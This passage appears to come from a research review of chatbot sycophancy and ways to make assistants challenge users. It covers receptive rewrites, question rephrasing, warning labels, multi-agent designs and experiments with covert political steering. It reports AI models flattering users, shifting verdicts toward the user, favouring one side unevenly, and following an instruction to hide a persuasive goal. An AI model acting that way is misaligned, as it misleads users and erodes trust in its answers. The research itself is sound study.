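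Later experiments have tested disagreement, but mostly not under these conditions. Researchers usually assign people to a challenging chatbot at random, so the results may not apply to people who ask for one. In the closest test of harshness, Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot moderated opinions no more than their gentler ones did, and it left people colder towards their opponents.

### Disagreeing politely

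*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politeness helps people listen to a challenge or makes the challenge sound like agreement. The study used posts from r/AmITheAsshole and replies telling the poster that they were in the wrong. An AI model rewrote each reply to be more receptive by acknowledging the poster's view, hedging and pointing out common ground, while keeping the verdict. The researchers then asked 200 people to compare the originals with the rewrites.

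The rewrites raised the rated quality of human replies by 1.50 points on a 7-point scale, but of AI replies by only 0.13, probably because the AI replies were more receptive to begin with. Participants also thought the writer would be more likely to listen to the rewritten version. The results were similar among participants who agreed that the writer was in the wrong, so sympathy for the writer does not explain them. But participants were guessing how somebody else would react, so the results don't show that a polite verdict changes more minds.

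Asking a model to be receptive can also change what it concludes. Isley and colleagues gave models each conflict twice, once from the user's point of view and once as a neutral account in the third person. Their measure of deference is equivalent to:

deference = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of verdicts kinder to the user in the first version − share harsher)

A score of 0.5 means that the user's point of view makes no difference on balance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Kinder verdicts were 6 percentage points less common than harsher ones before the instruction and 12 points more common after it. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

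A two-stage method mostly avoided this. The model first wrote its reply, then revised the tone while keeping to its original judgement. Both models became much more receptive, but their deference scores rose by only about 0.01.

The study also found that rewriting human replies to be more receptive raised their scores on common tests of social sycophancy, even though 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. Training a chatbot to score low on such tests could therefore make it curt without making it less sycophantic.

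### Asking questions

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of alternatives to the ordinary chatbot, describes several experiments with chatbots that ask questions, mostly in education. Xi and colleagues tested a questioning chatbot with 94 university students. Those who used it scored higher on their research projects and on a measure of reflective thinking. Singh and colleagues added prompts about the user's own thinking to AI-assisted searches, and people explored more topics and asked more critical questions. Favero and colleagues also reported better results from a questioning chatbot, but their students were simulated, so that experiment is weak evidence about people.

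As Ghosh and colleagues describe them, none of these experiments measured whether people changed a belief or became less overconfident. A student could reflect for longer and end up more certain of a mistake. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot moderated political opinions, but it made arguments as well as asking questions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between questions and convergence. Questions may therefore improve how people work on a problem without moderating their opinions much.

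One variation asks users to commit to a position before they see the AI's counterarguments. This makes it harder for users to leave the thinking to the AI, but a public commitment could make some people more reluctant to back down.

### Presenting both sides, or several voices

The simplest two-sided design is a neutral chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a small test of one as part of a longer experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid 2,922 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account of its pros and cons. Afterwards, people who had the favourable chatbot were 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than those who had the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference had shrunk to 0.10.

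A balanced chatbot therefore seems to influence people less than a one-sided one. But the comparison doesn't show whether the balanced chatbot changed anyone's opinion, because the result would look the same if it had changed no one's. People kept their correct answers more often when two AI advisers debated than when they had a single adviser. On factual questions, however, giving a false claim half the space can make it look better supported than it is.

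Ghosh and colleagues go further, proposing that several AI characters answer at once. Their mock-up shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher side by side, and users can change how many there are and how much they differ. The idea comes from multiplayer games, where each player sees only part of the situation, but here the user has to combine the views alone. They suggest that people can follow about three to five characters at most.

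Nobody has tested the mock-up on users. The nearest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, on subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games. It is separate from the one in which students discussed economic growth. Several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people. Ghosh and colleagues take this as support for showing people several perspectives, but it also suggests that a group of AI characters can pressure people to conform. If four characters run on the same model and share a mistake, users may take their agreement for independent confirmation.

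### Warning people about the chatbot

Warnings are cheap, and lawmakers have taken an interest in them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the chat, which stated one of the following:

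- the chatbot is an AI and not a human
- it is an AI and may agree with users even when they are wrong
- the same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being

The first label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made people see it as less objective and less want to use it again. But no label significantly changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

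The two detailed labels lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals extending to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. Both intervals include 0.15, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, so a small benefit remains possible. By comparison, the gap between an affirming and a disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' earlier live chats was about 0.63 standard deviations (calculated from the published interval), roughly seven times the estimated effect of these labels.

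Other research also suggests that warnings are not enough. Ye, Kraut and Rathje pooled experiments with 3,982 people and six interventions, and found that warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but hardly changed its influence on them. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who reason perfectly and talk to an agreeable chatbot. PPC Land reports that some of these users still became confident in false beliefs, and that neither warning them nor restricting the chatbot to facts solved the problem.

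Disclosing a chatbot's instructions did reduce its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100, and with a label identifying the chatbot as an AI it rose by 13.1. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points.

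The AI label probably failed because it added nothing new, as at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who saw the fuller disclosure learned what to expect in that particular conversation, and they reported arguing against the chatbot more. People warned that a chatbot may agree with users who are wrong still don't know whether they are wrong now. They may also be less inclined to argue with a chatbot that takes their side.

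This result is a problem for designers who follow Cai and colleagues' advice on consent, because fully briefing people about a chatbot that will argue against them could remove much of its effect. The effect might shrink less when users have asked for the argument themselves, since the people in this experiment learned that a campaign had told the chatbot to hide its purpose.

### Turning a statement into a question

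A developer can hide how committed the user is to a claim, instead of telling the model to disagree. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in how certain they sounded, whose view they expressed and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 questions and statements, and two AI models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

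Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher (about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale). "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement. Attributing the view to "the user" instead of "I" reduced sycophancy a little.

The researchers then tested ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. In the table, lower estimates mean less of it.

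| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| The model answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rephrased it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A second model rephrased it and passed on the question | −0.55 |

These estimates come from an ordered logistic regression, in which a difference of *d* normally changes the odds of a reply scoring above any given level by a factor of e^*d*. Read this way, the instruction cut the odds by a factor of about 1.9, rephrasing by the same model by 2.6, and rephrasing by a second model by 5.4. The last method probably works best because the answering model is not shown how sure the user was.

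This makes a chatbot less agreeable, but not necessarily challenging. The experiment included no users, so it cannot show whether anyone would become less certain. It also covered only single replies to invented messages, and two of the three models tested were also the graders. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for a general audience, advises developers to add the rephrasing step to their instructions, and advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. This advice is easy to follow, but a question can also carry an opinion. For example, "Why is my sister so unreasonable?" assumes that the sister is unreasonable.

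*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on wording that takes the user's view for granted. Telling Llama not to be sycophantic made it agree more. The same kind of instruction made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrect and disagree with the user's position more than they would have without it. A single sentence in a system prompt is therefore an unreliable way to get independent answers.

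### What companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users and to keep the facts the same however a question is phrased. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for tactful honesty, even when it is unwelcome. Neither document includes an instruction to oppose users routinely. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Real Talk, an optional conversation style for its Copilot chatbot meant to challenge users' assumptions. An optional mode comes closer to meeting Cai and colleagues' condition of consent than a rule for everyone does.

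Companies publish rules for how their models should behave, but tests give mixed evidence on whether the models follow them. In Isley and colleagues' research on moral conflicts, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had deference scores between 0.47 and 0.50 without any special instruction, so their verdicts did not lean towards the user. But all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed gave arguments that favoured the user's side. A model may reach an independent verdict on a quarrel and still choose arguments that suit the person asking.

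Ghosh and colleagues object to a single company writing one set of values for users worldwide. They propose several voices instead, but this would not remove the problem, because somebody would still have to choose which voices to include.

### When the user is right

A chatbot that always disagrees will sometimes argue people out of correct beliefs, as the devil's-advocate experiments found. Reducing a model's tendency to agree can cause the same problem, even without a rule that it must disagree. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, to make a model less agreeable. When users wrote in a neutral style, steering reduced the model's agreement with correct statements of fact from 100% to 70%. When they wrote casually, as if to a friend, it fell by only 3%. The model had hardly been sycophantic in the neutral style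 before steering, so steering could do little good there.

A better approach is to challenge people only when there is evidence that they are wrong. The chatbot first works out its own answer without seeing the user's opinion, and objects only if the two differ. Isley and colleagues' two-stage method and the rephrasing method each provide part of this design. Bo and colleagues' experiment with students suggests that selective correction can work, at least when the model has the solutions to check against.

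How well this works depends on how often the chatbot is right and how often the user is wrong. If *w* is the share of users who are wrong and *c* is the chatbot's accuracy, whatever the user thinks, then on a yes-or-no question:

share of challenges aimed at people who are wrong = *wc* ÷ (*wc* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose that 30 out of 100 users are wrong and the chatbot is right 80% of the time. Under a fixed rule, the chatbot challenges all 100, so only 30% of its challenges are deserved. If it checks first, it challenges 24 of the 30 users who are wrong and 14 of the 70 who are right, so 63% are deserved. But if only 5 users in 100 are wrong, that 63% falls to 17%. On questions that people nearly always get right, even a fairly accurate chatbot should object only when its evidence is strong.

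Many disputes have no agreed answer. In Isley and colleagues' study, participants disagreed 27% of the time even when both Reddit's top commenter and an AI model blamed the writer of a post. In such cases, a chatbot can explain its reasons or describe how the other person might see the quarrel, but it has weaker grounds for telling the user to change their mind.

### Steering political opinion

A company that can make its chatbot argue with people can also choose which opinions it argues against. Velez and colleagues tested how much influence this would give a company. They built a chatbot service, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then observed them for another eight. For some participants, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation.

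Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single conversation that openly argued against people's views moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason is that people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. Only 60% of the hidden-argument group had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But if the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on that 60% was still only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to have little effect, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up over time.

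This is somewhat reassuring about secret steering, but much less so about a mode that openly challenges people's politics, which would resemble the conversation that had ten times the effect. Defenders of such a mode could reply that it would argue against supporters and opponents alike, so it should make opinions more moderate without favouring a side.

The experiment shows why giving a chatbot equal instructions for each side may not be enough to keep it balanced. The chatbot argued more readily for basic income than against it. People assigned to hear the case for the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning it, compared with 1.8 for people assigned to hear the case against. The chatbot also tended to concede the policy's benefits before criticising it, but often argued in favour without mentioning drawbacks. A company could therefore favour one side without intending to,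 and would have to compare the arguments its chatbot makes for each side to find out. Publishing the instructions would also help, given how much influence Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost when people could read those given to it.

### Challenging someone who is vulnerable

A chatbot that questions someone's recent decision to leave a violent partner could do them serious harm. The politeness experiment is little help in judging this risk, because Isley and colleagues left out posts about subjects such as abuse. The three-week experiment found no difference in average well-being between users of challenging and sycophantic chatbots, but harm to a few people might not show up in an average.

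A chatbot that always agrees with a person in distress may strengthen a harmful belief, so constant agreement is not a safe alternative to challenge. Cai and colleagues recommend asking people whether they are ready for criticism, letting them control how harsh it is and talking it over afterwards. They doubt that a system can reliably judge a person's state of mind from sensors or social media. However, people in distress may also misjudge what they can cope with. Nobody has yet compared these safeguards in an experiment with vulnerable users.
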